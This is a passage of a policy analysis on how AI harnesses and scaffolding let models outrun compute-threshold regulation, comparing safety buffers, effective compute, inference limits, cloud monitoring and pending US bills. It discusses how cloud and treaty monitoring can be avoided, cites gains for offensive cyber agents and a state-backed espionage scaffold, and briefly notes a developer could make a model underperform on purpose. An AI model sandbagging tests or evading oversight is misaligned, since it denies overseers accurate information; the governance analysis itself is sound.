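Google's own stronger configuration, Gemini 3 Deep Think, scored 45% at about $77 per puzzle, according to TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025). Poetiq's gain over that result, the best Google had shown, was 9 points rather than 23, but Poetiq's system cost less than half as much per puzzle.

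Poetiq also moved quickly to a new model. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days of the Gemini result, and Poetiq soon reported 75% with it. That score came from the public set of puzzles, where many models do better than on the partly private set used for the verified 54%, so the difference between the two scores does not measure how much the new model added.

Developers later overtook these results. IntuitionLabs lists scores of 83.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and 84.6% for a later version of Deep Think, but also 95.1% and 97.9% for two outside systems. If those scores are comparable, outsiders still led by more than 10 points. ARC Prize expects developers to build general improvements of this kind into their own products, while specialists continue to get the best results on particular tasks. If so, developers' tests will gradually include today's outside methods but will keep missing some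 of the newest specialised ones.

Poetiq's result shows that a small company can improve on a large developer's best published result within weeks of a model's release. It does not show that Google's safety tests missed anything, because ARC-AGI-2 contains no dangerous tasks and a company has no duty to get the highest possible score on a puzzle benchmark. The puzzles also come with examples that a system can use to check its answers, which makes repeated attempts unusually effective.

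Cybersecurity tasks often have an equally clear test of success. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with eight hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. They used an open model with 32 billion parameters and allowed no help from a stronger model or human experts. On 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students, the agent's success rate rose by more than 40% from a baseline of 58%. If that increase is relative to the baseline, the final rate was at least 81%. The computing time cost less than $36.

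The baseline allowed one attempt per exercise, while the improved figure includes methods that make many, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts rather than better scaffolding. For the same money, methods that the agent used during an exercise raised its performance more than improving the agent in advance. Many of these methods depend on restarting after a failure, which is not always possible against a real target. Results on easy exercises are also weak evidence about serious attacks.

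Still, eight hours on an H100, at its rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, come to no more than 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/300,000 of the EU threshold. The model was almost certainly below that threshold too. With 32 billion parameters, it would have needed about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and even the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro used only 33 trillion in pre-training.

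Wei and colleagues also reviewed how others tested frontier models for cybersecurity risks. OpenAI allowed 12 attempts per task for o3 and o4-mini, Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the British and American AI safety institutes allowed 10 for o1. None of these testers searched for a better scaffold. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number of attempts, and the number of steps in each, until the results stop improving, and show that this has happened. This would be a practical way to apply the Code's elicitation standard, and the safety margin would then have to cover only what testers could not try.

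### Which gains retesting can reach

Developer testing is most useful when the model is above the threshold and people can use it only through the developer's servers. The developer can then run a newly published harness against the model and, if the result is alarming, strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The developer may also notice misuse that public leaderboards don't show. Goemans and colleagues cite a complex scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code for a spying campaign in 2025. Anthropic later reported disrupting the campaign.

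An open-weight model above the threshold gets the same tests before release, but testing after release is much less useful. The provider can warn people about a dangerous new harness and stop distributing the weights, but it cannot recall existing copies. Its safety margin must therefore cover every harness that people may build during the model's useful life, not just those likely to appear before the next six-monthly report. As a partial solution, the Code suggests withholding the weights at first and observing how people use the model through controlled access.

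These duties normally don't apply to models below the threshold. A provider that has signed the Code may run a new harness on its own large model, but it has no duty to test other companies' small ones. Better elicitation standards therefore help people understand the strongest models, but they don't show when weaker ones have become dangerous.

Private harnesses are difficult to detect even when the model is covered. The Code's transparency chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), requires a model provider to give companies that build on its model the information they need to understand it, normally within 14 days of a request. The Code does not require those companies to tell the provider about their harnesses. The provider must document how others have built its model into larger systems, but only as far as it knows. If a company uses the model through the provider's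 servers, the provider may be able to tell from the requests what the company's agent can do. If the company runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the provider receives no requests and will probably learn about the harness only if the company publishes it or somebody reports harm.

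## Ways to adjust compute thresholds for scaffolding and inference

Testing duties apply only to models that cross a threshold, so several researchers have proposed moving the threshold or changing what counts towards it. In a hypothetical case for comparing these proposals, a company downloads an open-weight model with 50 billion parameters, which another developer trained on 10 trillion tokens using 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft treaty, gives about the same figure for DeepSeek-V3. The company then optimizes a harness until the model performs like a similar one trained with four times as much compute, or 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a large gain for a harness search, but not an impossible one. The model with its harness now performs like one just above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but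 nobody has had to notify the Commission.

### Lowering the threshold by an assumed gain

Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could add a safety buffer of "an order of magnitude or so" for enhancements that nobody has invented yet. If T is the training compute at which regulators begin to worry, and g is the gain they expect from later enhancements, then:

- adjusted threshold = T / g

With a tenfold buffer, the EU's threshold would fall to 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would still calculate training compute before and during training, as they do now. The regulator would only have to choose g. The developer of the example model would have to notify the Commission and test the model, and a buffer of 3.4 would have been just enough to require this. The harness company would still have no duty, and the developer would probably finish its first tests before the harness existed. In the three American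 states, a tenfold buffer would lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would still fall below it.

According to the draft treaty, 50 to 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. About 30 exceeded 10²⁵ that April, so the buffer would have added roughly 20 to 70 models to those above the EU threshold. It would have raised the number above the states' threshold from 2 to about 30. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, it would raise that number from 81 to 165 at the end of 2028. In 2024, Heim and Koessler called covering models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP a "very cautious approach" because many of them might turn out to be harmless.

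A tenfold buffer more than covers the gains that harness searches have produced on new tasks, but it may be too small for tasks where an agent can make many attempts and check the answers easily. Heim and Koessler doubt that enhancements will let models skip several generations of training compute.

Better training methods would also use up the buffer. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* cites an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, and suggests that the recent rate is faster. At a threefold annual decline, a tenfold buffer would last about two years. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would regulate more small developers each time.

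Heim and Koessler also mention a threshold automatically set at one-tenth of the training compute of the model that used the most. This would worsen the problem in the example. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took nearly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would be at least 4.6 × 10²⁵, well above the EU's current one. The threshold would rise as frontier models use more training compute, even though a better harness can make models far behind the frontier more capable.

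### Effective compute

Regulators could instead change the quantity that they compare with the threshold. Effective compute adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in training methods since an older reference model:

- effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain over the reference model

Suppose the reference model is two years old and efficiency has improved threefold each year. The example model then has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁴ × 9, or 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold even without a better harness. Using effective compute would therefore cover new models that match old ones above the threshold with less training compute. But the developer could only forecast the figure before training, because the efficiency gain depends on how well the finished model performs.

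Whether the harness affects effective compute depends on how regulators measure performance. If they use the model's error in predicting text, the harness makes no difference, because the weights stay the same. If they use a benchmark for agents, the fourfold gain would raise effective compute to about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the state thresholds too. But testing the model in the new harness would already give the regulator a direct measurement of what the agent can do, and converting it into FLOP would only add uncertainty.

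Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. Researchers have not agreed on which performance measure to use, when to test a model or which prompting techniques to allow. A developer could select convenient tests or make its model underperform on purpose, and outsiders might need confidential information to check the result. Heim and Koessler think a standard set of benchmarks might eventually make effective compute a useful summary figure, like GDP per capita.

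Companies have better access to their own models. Heim and Koessler cite safety policies from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024 as examples of using effective compute to decide when to run tests during development. These policies are weak evidence of what the companies do now, because by 2025 Anthropic had reached version 2.2 of its policy and Google DeepMind version 3.0. Even if the practice continues, a testing schedule based on a company's own training would not account for a harness that someone else built.

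### A lower threshold for reasoning models

Ord suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and adding a lower one, at about 10²⁴, for models whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of inference. A good reason to treat these models differently is that reasoning models achieved a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on some maths and science benchmarks, according to Ruiloba Portilla. Under Ord's proposal, developers would have to report both their training compute and the kind of post-training they used.

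The example model would be covered only if it had received such training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it, show how fine the distinction could be. R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by MIRI's figures, only slightly more than V3, and a harness company could use either model. Ord's rule would clearly cover R1, but whether it covered V3 would depend on how regulators defined the relevant post-training.

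A scaffold can also supply extra inference to a model that wasn't trained to reason at length, as LATS did with GPT-3.5, so the lower threshold could miss some models that benefit greatly from one. Ord himself objects that the rule would be more complicated and have fewer clear boundaries. Since developers now train most leading models to reason, the rule might work much like a general threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP.

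### MIRI's limit on post-training

MIRI's draft treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. It would separately limit post-training to 10²³ FLOP, mainly for models that already exist when the treaty takes effect. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the same figures. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI treaties, compares eight proposals and lists a strict post-training limit only for MIRI's.

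The separate limit exists because people have already downloaded many models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty can't realistically stop them from using those models, but it may be able to stop them from making large changes to the weights.

If the example model existed before the treaty, the company could keep using it and improve the harness freely. The treaty defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, which a harness search does not do. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes prompting and other methods that leave the parameters unchanged. Training on the traces would count, but Xu's search plus one round of training on its traces comes to only about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The post-training limit is 670 times higher, and the monitoring threshold is 67 times higher.

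Other limits on modifying the example model would be looser. The EU's one-third rule would apply at 10²⁴ FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommended that the United States count fine-tuning towards its threshold once it uses more than 15% of the original training compute, or 4.5 × 10²³ FLOP here. They based this on evidence that fine-tuning improves a language model's general performance by about 2% when it uses 14.4% of that compute. A harness search would not reach any of these limits, even if its inference counted.

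The treaty would be far more effective if nobody had trained the model yet, because a new run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. It also allows a quick response to new techniques. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the thresholds immediately for 30 days if delay would create a security risk, but the executive council would have to approve the change after that. Lowering the thresholds would not affect a harness already running on an existing model. MIRI acknowledges that it is uncertain how post-training and inference affect performance, and recommends conservative thresholds because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

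### Counting inference towards a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that the EU and the United States consider inference compute when calculating thresholds. They use much the same exchange rates between training and inference compute as Villalobos and Atkinson, but caution that these rates come from experiments that were not designed to measure the tradeoff.

A regulator could use such a rate to convert extra inference into training compute. If the company's harness called the model 20 times as often as before, the increase would be worth 20⁰·⁷, or about 8 times, the training compute under Ord's rule of thumb. The model would then count as 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

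But this calculation measures how much inference the harness uses, not how much it improves the agent. The most useful repair in Hugging Face's legal experiment corrected where the agent saved its files, which needs hardly any extra inference. A harness that improved only through such repairs would leave the model at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A harness that wasted tokens would raise the figure without making the agent more capable, and one that saved tokens, as SoL-Pi did, would lower it. Pistillo and Villalobos list scaffolding separately, among the techniques that need more research.

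The model's developer could not do this calculation before release, because it depends on what each customer does later. The same weights might be above the threshold in one company's product and below it in another's. Ord therefore objects that the threshold would regulate dangerous uses of a model, whereas current thresholds are meant to identify models that could be dangerous.

Setting a threshold on total inference would avoid the conversion, but the total depends heavily on the number of users:

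- total inference = compute per task × number of tasks

The example model uses about 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A homework app with a million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, needs 10²¹ FLOP a day. A criminal group looking for software flaws would use the same amount in 1,000 attempts of 10 million tokens each. With 100 million users, the homework app would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, while the criminals might stop after finding one flaw. The total therefore reflects the app's popularity more than what either group can do with the model.

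A compute limit per task would distinguish the criminals from the student, since each criminal attempt uses 1,000 times as much compute as the student does in a day. But the criminals could split the work across several accounts, and a company with a long programming job might use just as many tokens for a legitimate purpose. Enforcing the limit would also require deciding which requests belong to the same task.

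Training thresholds let regulators deal with a few large companies and mostly leave users alone. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that if governments can monitor and control the use of AI in detail, they may abuse people's rights.

### What cloud providers can see

Companies that host models already collect some of the information a rule on inference would need. In a September 2026 taxonomy, Ansari describes 20 ways to govern AI during inference, divided into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Fifteen rely on technology that major providers already use. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all record the tokens used in each request, link requests to an account and limit how fast a customer can use a model.

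A high readiness rating means only that the technology exists. Ansari considers 13 of the 20 methods adequate against a user with few resources, three against a user with the resources of a state, and none against a state that runs the model on its own computers. These are largely one person's judgements. A second rater checked the readiness ratings of seven methods and agreed on five.

Goemans and colleagues discuss three ways cloud providers could monitor use: checking customers' identities, scanning for dangerous content and looking for unusual patterns of computation. They think combining these is most promising. For example, a provider might inspect selected records when a content warning coincides with a jump in inference, unless a verified customer has a legitimate reason for the jump. They are unsure whether misuse will require enough inference to be noticeable.

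The harness search in the example probably wouldn't stand out to a cloud provider. If the company runs its open-weight model on rented chips, the provider knows how many chips it uses and for how long, but may not see the prompts or results. A single H100 could do the computation for Xu's search in about 11 hours at its rated speed, or in less than five days at a tenth of that speed. Many ordinary customers use far more compute.

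Checking which model a customer is running would not help either. Ansari finds that this check can expose someone who has secretly fine-tuned a model, because the weights no longer match. A new scaffold does not change the weights, so the check would correctly identify the original model. Ansari groups people who build scaffolds with those who fine-tune models, but the group's ratings concern changes to the weights.

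Reports of capability evaluations come closest to revealing the gain. An official can compare the model's score in the new harness with earlier scores, but only if someone has run the test and reported the result honestly. Ansari notes that none of the providers offers a cryptographic guarantee that the results are genuine.

Privacy limits what providers can keep and inspect. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveilling communications than to financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether laws such as the EU's data protection regulation would allow enough of it. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring records for 30 days, and approved customers can have their content excluded. Goemans and colleagues also question whether scanning at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable. Technology that hides data from the cloud provider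 during processing might help, but it needs further development.

A company with its own computers can avoid this monitoring. Even MIRI's treaty, which is much stricter than any current law, would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a tenth of its rated speed, it could do the computation for about three searches like Xu's each day.

The treaty's inspectors might not stop the search in a monitored data centre either. They could prevent training by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than inference. A harness search would still work because it consists of inference. The treaty's notes acknowledge that it is much easier to verify whether someone is creating a new AI than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work.

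Another difficulty, according to Ansari, is that some networks split a single request among computers in different countries, so no single provider sees the whole computation. For models that people run privately, Ansari proposes regulating the chips as a fallback.

### Which misses each proposal addresses

These proposals either assume a gain from better scaffolding in advance or rely on something that may accompany it, such as more training or more inference. None of them detects better scaffolding directly. The table compares how they address the three ways a threshold can miss gains from scaffolding.

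| Proposal | A model below the threshold performs like one above it | A downstream developer does no training | A new harness makes an old assessment out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety buffer | Covers more such models, up to the assumed gain | No effect on the downstream developer | Does not prompt a new test |
| Effective compute | Covers gains from better training, and harness gains only if someone tests for them | No effect unless the rule also covers harness builders | Helps only if someone tests again |
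| Ord's lower threshold | Covers reasoning models above about 10²⁴ FLOP | No effect on the downstream developer | Does not prompt a new test |
| MIRI's post-training limit | Restricts large changes to existing weights | Leaves harness work unrestricted | Does not prompt a new test |
| Inference threshold | Covers models used with enough inference | Could cover the company running the agent | Could prompt a test if inference rises |
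| Cloud monitoring | Could flag suspicious use of any hosted model | Could identify the company running the agent | Could prompt a test if use looks unusual |

The safety buffer is the simplest way to bring the example model into the EU's system, because it needs no new measurements and applies before anyone builds the harness. Only an inference threshold or cloud monitoring could apply to the company that built the harness, and a company could avoid both by running an efficient harness on its own computers.

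## Triggers based on capability, company or deployed system

Lawmakers could also base duties on something other than training compute. They could test what a system can do, regulate any company that spends enough on AI research, put duties on whoever builds the finished product, or limit how much of their research laboratories let AI do. Bills in Congress and the California legislature draw on several of these ideas, and at least one combines them with a compute threshold.

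### Testing what a system can do

Under a capability trigger, duties begin when a system reaches a set score, such as a success rate on cyberattack tasks or a value on an index that combines many benchmarks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, recommend that the US government learn to measure frontier models with a single metric such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. They would include some private benchmarks, which are harder for companies to game. A House bill introduced on 25 June 2026 takes a simpler approach and would require developers to report the dangerous capabilities of their frontier models (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026).

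This kind of trigger responds most directly to better scaffolding. In the hypothetical case used to compare adjusted compute thresholds, a harness made a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP perform like one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵. A test of the finished agent would pick up that gain however the company had achieved it. But the score also depends on how the testers run the agent. The trigger applies if:

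- S(M, H, B) ≥ L

Here S is the score, M is the model, H is the harness, B is the budget of attempts and inference compute, and L is the legal limit. Training compute depends only on M, so the model's developer can calculate it. For a capability trigger, someone must also decide which H and B to use.

The scaffold and the budget for attempts both make a large difference. Suppose the limit were 70% on the harder GAIA questions in Starace's experiment, excluding attempts that failed because of the interface fault. One of the five models would have crossed it in the ReAct scaffold, and four in either planning scaffold. A model with a 20% chance of solving each task scores about 20% with one attempt, but 89% if it gets ten attempts and needs only one to succeed. Chance also matters, since a model with a true success rate of 57% would reach a limit of 60% in about three out of ten tests of 100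 tasks each.

A regulator could prescribe one standard harness and a fixed number of attempts. Different testers would then get similar results, but they would not learn what the model can do in a better harness. If the rule instead refers to the best harness available, a model can cross the limit months after release because someone else has published a better one. Defenders of capability triggers can reply that the trigger is meant to catch such gains. A workable compromise would be to classify models in a standard harness first, so that developers at least know their initial classification, and then retest them at regular intervals in the best public harnesses.

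Officials also have to decide which systems to test. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* raises this problem for the EU, whose definition of systemic risk depends on capability. The AI Office cannot evaluate every general-purpose model, so the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is likely to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it provides a cutoff. A capability trigger may therefore need compute or company size as a first filter, and would then miss some of the systems that the filter misses.

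Testing also takes skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework that would make testing a condition of release. It warns that this requirement would bind only as far as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, allows. The framework relies on private assessors, an industry that would have to be built from scratch. The review suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier laboratories.

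Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expects government agencies to struggle to hire enough experts but also sees a risk in private testing. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many risky securities got top ratings. Lorica would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products against independent standards.

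None of these arrangements was designed for downstream systems, and there are far more than five of those. The model's developer may not have the harness. The company that makes the harness probably lacks tests for biological or cyber risks, and some of those tests are too sensitive to share. Government testers could run published harnesses on open-weight models without anyone's help. For private harnesses, they would need either a power to demand access or a duty on companies to submit their systems. A company that has never tested its agent on dangerous tasks may not realise that such a duty applies.

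### Regulating the company

In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large AI developers as companies, identified by how much they spend on research and development, an approach known as entity-based regulation. A regulator would look at the whole company rather than check whether each new model or version exceeds a threshold.

Ball had criticised compute thresholds a year earlier, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Ball argued that developers already want to use less compute because it costs money, and that a threshold gives them another reason to do so. Company size is different because companies generally want to grow. The essay cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks differently according to how much capital they hold. Ball acknowledged that size-based rules also create incentive problems, and did not yet propose one for AI.

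The argument is stronger for revenue or capital than for research spending, which a company would gladly cut if it could get the same results for less. Cheap automated harness searches may help it do so. But competition pushes the leading laboratories to spend more, and few would spend less just to avoid regulation.

California may soon adopt a version of this trigger. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. AB 1's strongest requirements would apply to "large frontier developers", which spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). A spending test would cover well-funded start-ups whose revenue is too low to trigger SB 53's heavier duties.

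AB 1 would place independent evaluators, assigned by the state, inside these large developers, where they could find a powerful harness that the company never releases. All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally as well as before release. If the assessment has to reflect how staff will use the model, it would include the company's own harness. The evaluators might then have less need to argue about whether a new harness "substantially modifies" a model, which SB 53 leaves open.

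A small harness developer would almost certainly escape a spending trigger. AB 1's trigger of $100 million is enough to pay for about 340,000 harness searches like Xu's. Even a large harness developer would escape AB 1 if it trained no frontier models, because the bill applies only to companies that train them. A rule based on spending alone might cover a company with a $150 million research budget for agents built on rented models, depending on whether "AI research and development" included work on harnesses.

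Ball argued in a 2024 essay that a threshold rising with the frontier will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capability with less compute. This is a good objection to the later proposal, because a spending trigger has the same weakness, and better harnesses make it worse. Supporters can answer, as defenders of compute thresholds do, that dangerous abilities usually appear first at the frontier. The largest companies also hold unreleased models, so visibility into those companies is valuable even if it doesn't help with the open-weight models that others adapt.

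### Duties on whoever builds the system

A third approach puts duties on the company that turns a model into a working agent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* argues that the EU's choice of the word "model" is becoming a drawback as systems and agents replace models as important sources of risk. Goemans and colleagues also want governments to start preparing rules for deployed systems.

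The most direct version would apply to anyone who makes a system much more capable than the model inside it. Regulators could measure the difference:

- gain from the system = score of the finished system − score of the same model in a reference harness

The choice of reference harness largely determines which companies are covered. A company that merely ran GPT-5 in SWE-agent would have added 34 points on a small set of software tasks if the reference were HAL's general scaffold, but nothing if it were SWE-agent. The size of the gain is also a poor guide to danger, because a system that rises from 10% to 40% on dangerous tasks may still be less worrying than one that rises from 75% to 80%.

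Combining a relative test with an absolute one would make more sense. The system's builder would have duties if the finished system crossed a dangerous capability level that the model had not crossed in its developer's tests. The model's developer would remain responsible for the abilities its tests had found, and the builder would be responsible for those it had added. This rule would cover even a company that had done no training, but the model's developer would have to share its test results with the builder.

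Simpler triggers use facts that officials can check without testing anything:

- Number of users. A rule for agents like the one for large platforms in the EU's Digital Services Act would catch popular products, but a criminal group needs only one user.
- Autonomy. A rule could cover agents that work for hours without approval or that control other software. The harness determines much of this, so the trigger is relevant to scaffolding, but ordinary coding agents would qualify in large numbers. A company might also avoid the rule by adding an approval button that users click without reading.
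- Sector. The EU AI Act already has requirements for systems used in areas such as critical infrastructure and access to education, whatever model is inside. Lorica favours existing laws for particular industries as the default way to regulate AI applications. This suits a medical or legal product much better than a general agent that someone turns to hacking.

The greatest difficulty is finding the few dangerous systems. Suppose companies run 10,000 agents, ten of which have a dangerous ability that their model's developer did not find. A screening test catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Officials then have about 509 flagged agents to investigate, only nine of which are dangerous. These numbers are invented, but when a danger is rare, most flagged agents will be harmless unless the test produces very few false alarms. Agents run privately by people who intend harm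 would probably not be among the 10,000.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicts the same problem as progress spreads to more companies. With many more developers using different methods, rules are more likely to be either ineffective or overbearing.

Regulators would not have to inspect every agent, though. They could start with systems that do unusually well on public leaderboards, as Poetiq's did, and with published harnesses that many people download. They could also require companies to report any dangerous ability they discover in their own systems. Because that rule alone would give companies a reason not to test, it would have to come with at least a basic testing requirement for agents sold for high-risk work.

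Liability could fill some of the remaining gap by letting injured people sue whoever built the system. But Lorica asks how a court would separate a fault in the model from a mistake by the company that deployed it. This is especially hard when the harm comes from combining a model with a harness, since the model may have been safe in its original harness and the harness safe with an earlier model.

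### Limits on AI that does AI research

The newest triggers concern laboratories that use AI to develop better AI. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The following week, Lifland and colleagues published their proposals for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

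They describe four options. The first is a temporary pause in improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. The second would let development continue but require a company to use, for example, 70% of its compute for customers and 25% for safety work whose code and outputs it publishes, leaving at most 5% for private research on better models. The third would bar companies from using a model for AI research until some months, perhaps nine, after its training ended.

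The fourth option sets a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate from all of a company's activities. For example, existential risk might have to stay below 1% a month, though a constant 1% would compound to about 11% over a year. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best regime if governments can carry it out well, but the estimates are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could abuse it more easily.

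*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, published later, on 17 November, by two members of the same team (Dean and Larsen, 2026), proposes that companies account for their compute by logging and classifying all their workloads and disclosing the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the result. In the paper's example of a company without limits, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 2% serves customers whose data the company later trains on. In its example with limits, the research share falls to 20% and the share for customers is 51%.

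A laboratory's search for a better harness would probably count as capabilities research under this scheme. Dean and Larsen include in that category compute that has "any positive capabilities effects", as well as internal inference that supports experiments. They admit they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. Their priority is to prevent companies from using compute in other categories to make large capability gains.

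Even if a harness search counts toward the limit, it is too small for the limit to constrain it. A laboratory with 100,000 H100 chips would have 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. Xu's search would take about 110 chip-hours at a tenth of the chip's rated speed, or 0.0003% of that total. Under a 20% limit on capabilities research, the laboratory could run about 60,000 such searches in the two weeks, or about 600 if a frontier model made each search need a hundred times as much compute. Dean and Larsen hope that careful auditing could keep errors to around 6%, which is far larger than any of these searches.

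Searches by outsiders would fall into a different category. When a downstream company rents a model and has it edit a harness, the laboratory records the company as an ordinary customer. Reserving a minimum share of compute for customers could even allow more of this work. Even if laboratories completely paused improvements to their models, customers could go on improving the software around those models.

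The nine-month delay has a similar gap. It runs from the end of training, and a new harness involves no training, so a laboratory could put a ten-month-old model into a new harness and use it for research at once. A limit based on tested capability would cover that combination if the testers used the new harness. Supporters of the delay could fairly reply that it is meant to slow the much larger gains from new models. The harness gains confirmed in controlled tests are a few points, and nobody has shown that they speed up AI research much.

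### Whether editing a harness is self-improvement

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would write several of these ideas into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026 with the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that leading developers would have to publish monthly figures on how much compute they use for safety and for advancing capabilities, and independent evaluators would verify them.

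The bill would limit the share of compute that these companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before taking such steps. Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them.

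In *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new bills, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, partly because recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away. A year ago, Mowshowitz would not have supported such a bill, for fear that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. The post also reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon worries about limits on shares of compute but supports other parts of the bill.

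Lorica objects that a rule on self-improvement needs a clear definition before anyone can enforce it. A laboratory might use a coding agent to improve its training software, or have the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Lorica distinguishes a single, bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements, and only the second kind can build on itself.

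Harness editing could be of either kind, depending on whether the agent works in the harness it edits, as Xu's agents did. Neither kind counts if the law defines self-improvement as AI training a more capable successor. A definition that covers any AI that improves an AI system would include both, but it would also apply to many companies that use a coding agent to fix their customer-service software.

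The definition matters much less for a limit on compute shares than for a ban. A company that leaves a harness search out of its monthly figures changes them by a tiny fraction of a percent. Under a ban, the same search might be illegal at any size. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package of bills, introduced the same day, that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Lawmakers would need to decide whether the moratorium covers an agent that rewrites its own prompts.

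### Which triggers the pending bills use

The best-known federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

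The bill grew out of a longer draft called the Great American AI Act, which used revenue as one test of which companies it covered. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a company needed more than $50 million in gross revenue to be a frontier developer, whereas the state laws use revenue only to define large developers. A news report carried by ArcaMax puts the draft's threshold for large developers at $500 million. A small company with an excellent harness but revenue of $50 million or less would not be a frontier developer under the draft.

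The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that none of the three main federal proposals would now override stronger state laws, and that all three would let the government block dangerous models.

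The second proposal is the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It refers to "frontier" models and laboratories but gives no compute, spending or capability threshold. Transformer adds that the proposal would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A limit on capability growth would raise the same questions about harnesses and budgets as a capability trigger.

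Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the remaining federal proposal, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its effect on scaffolding depends on how the bill defines "advanced" and whether a new harness counts as a release. If approval is a one-time decision about the weights, a harness that appears six months later would not require new approval.

The table covers these three proposals and the two California bills. The last column assumes a company that builds harnesses and does no training.

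| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main trigger | Would it cover the harness company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July and later revised | Being a large frontier developer | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline published on 19 November | Developing frontier models, with emergency powers based on danger | Probably not, but the final definitions will decide |
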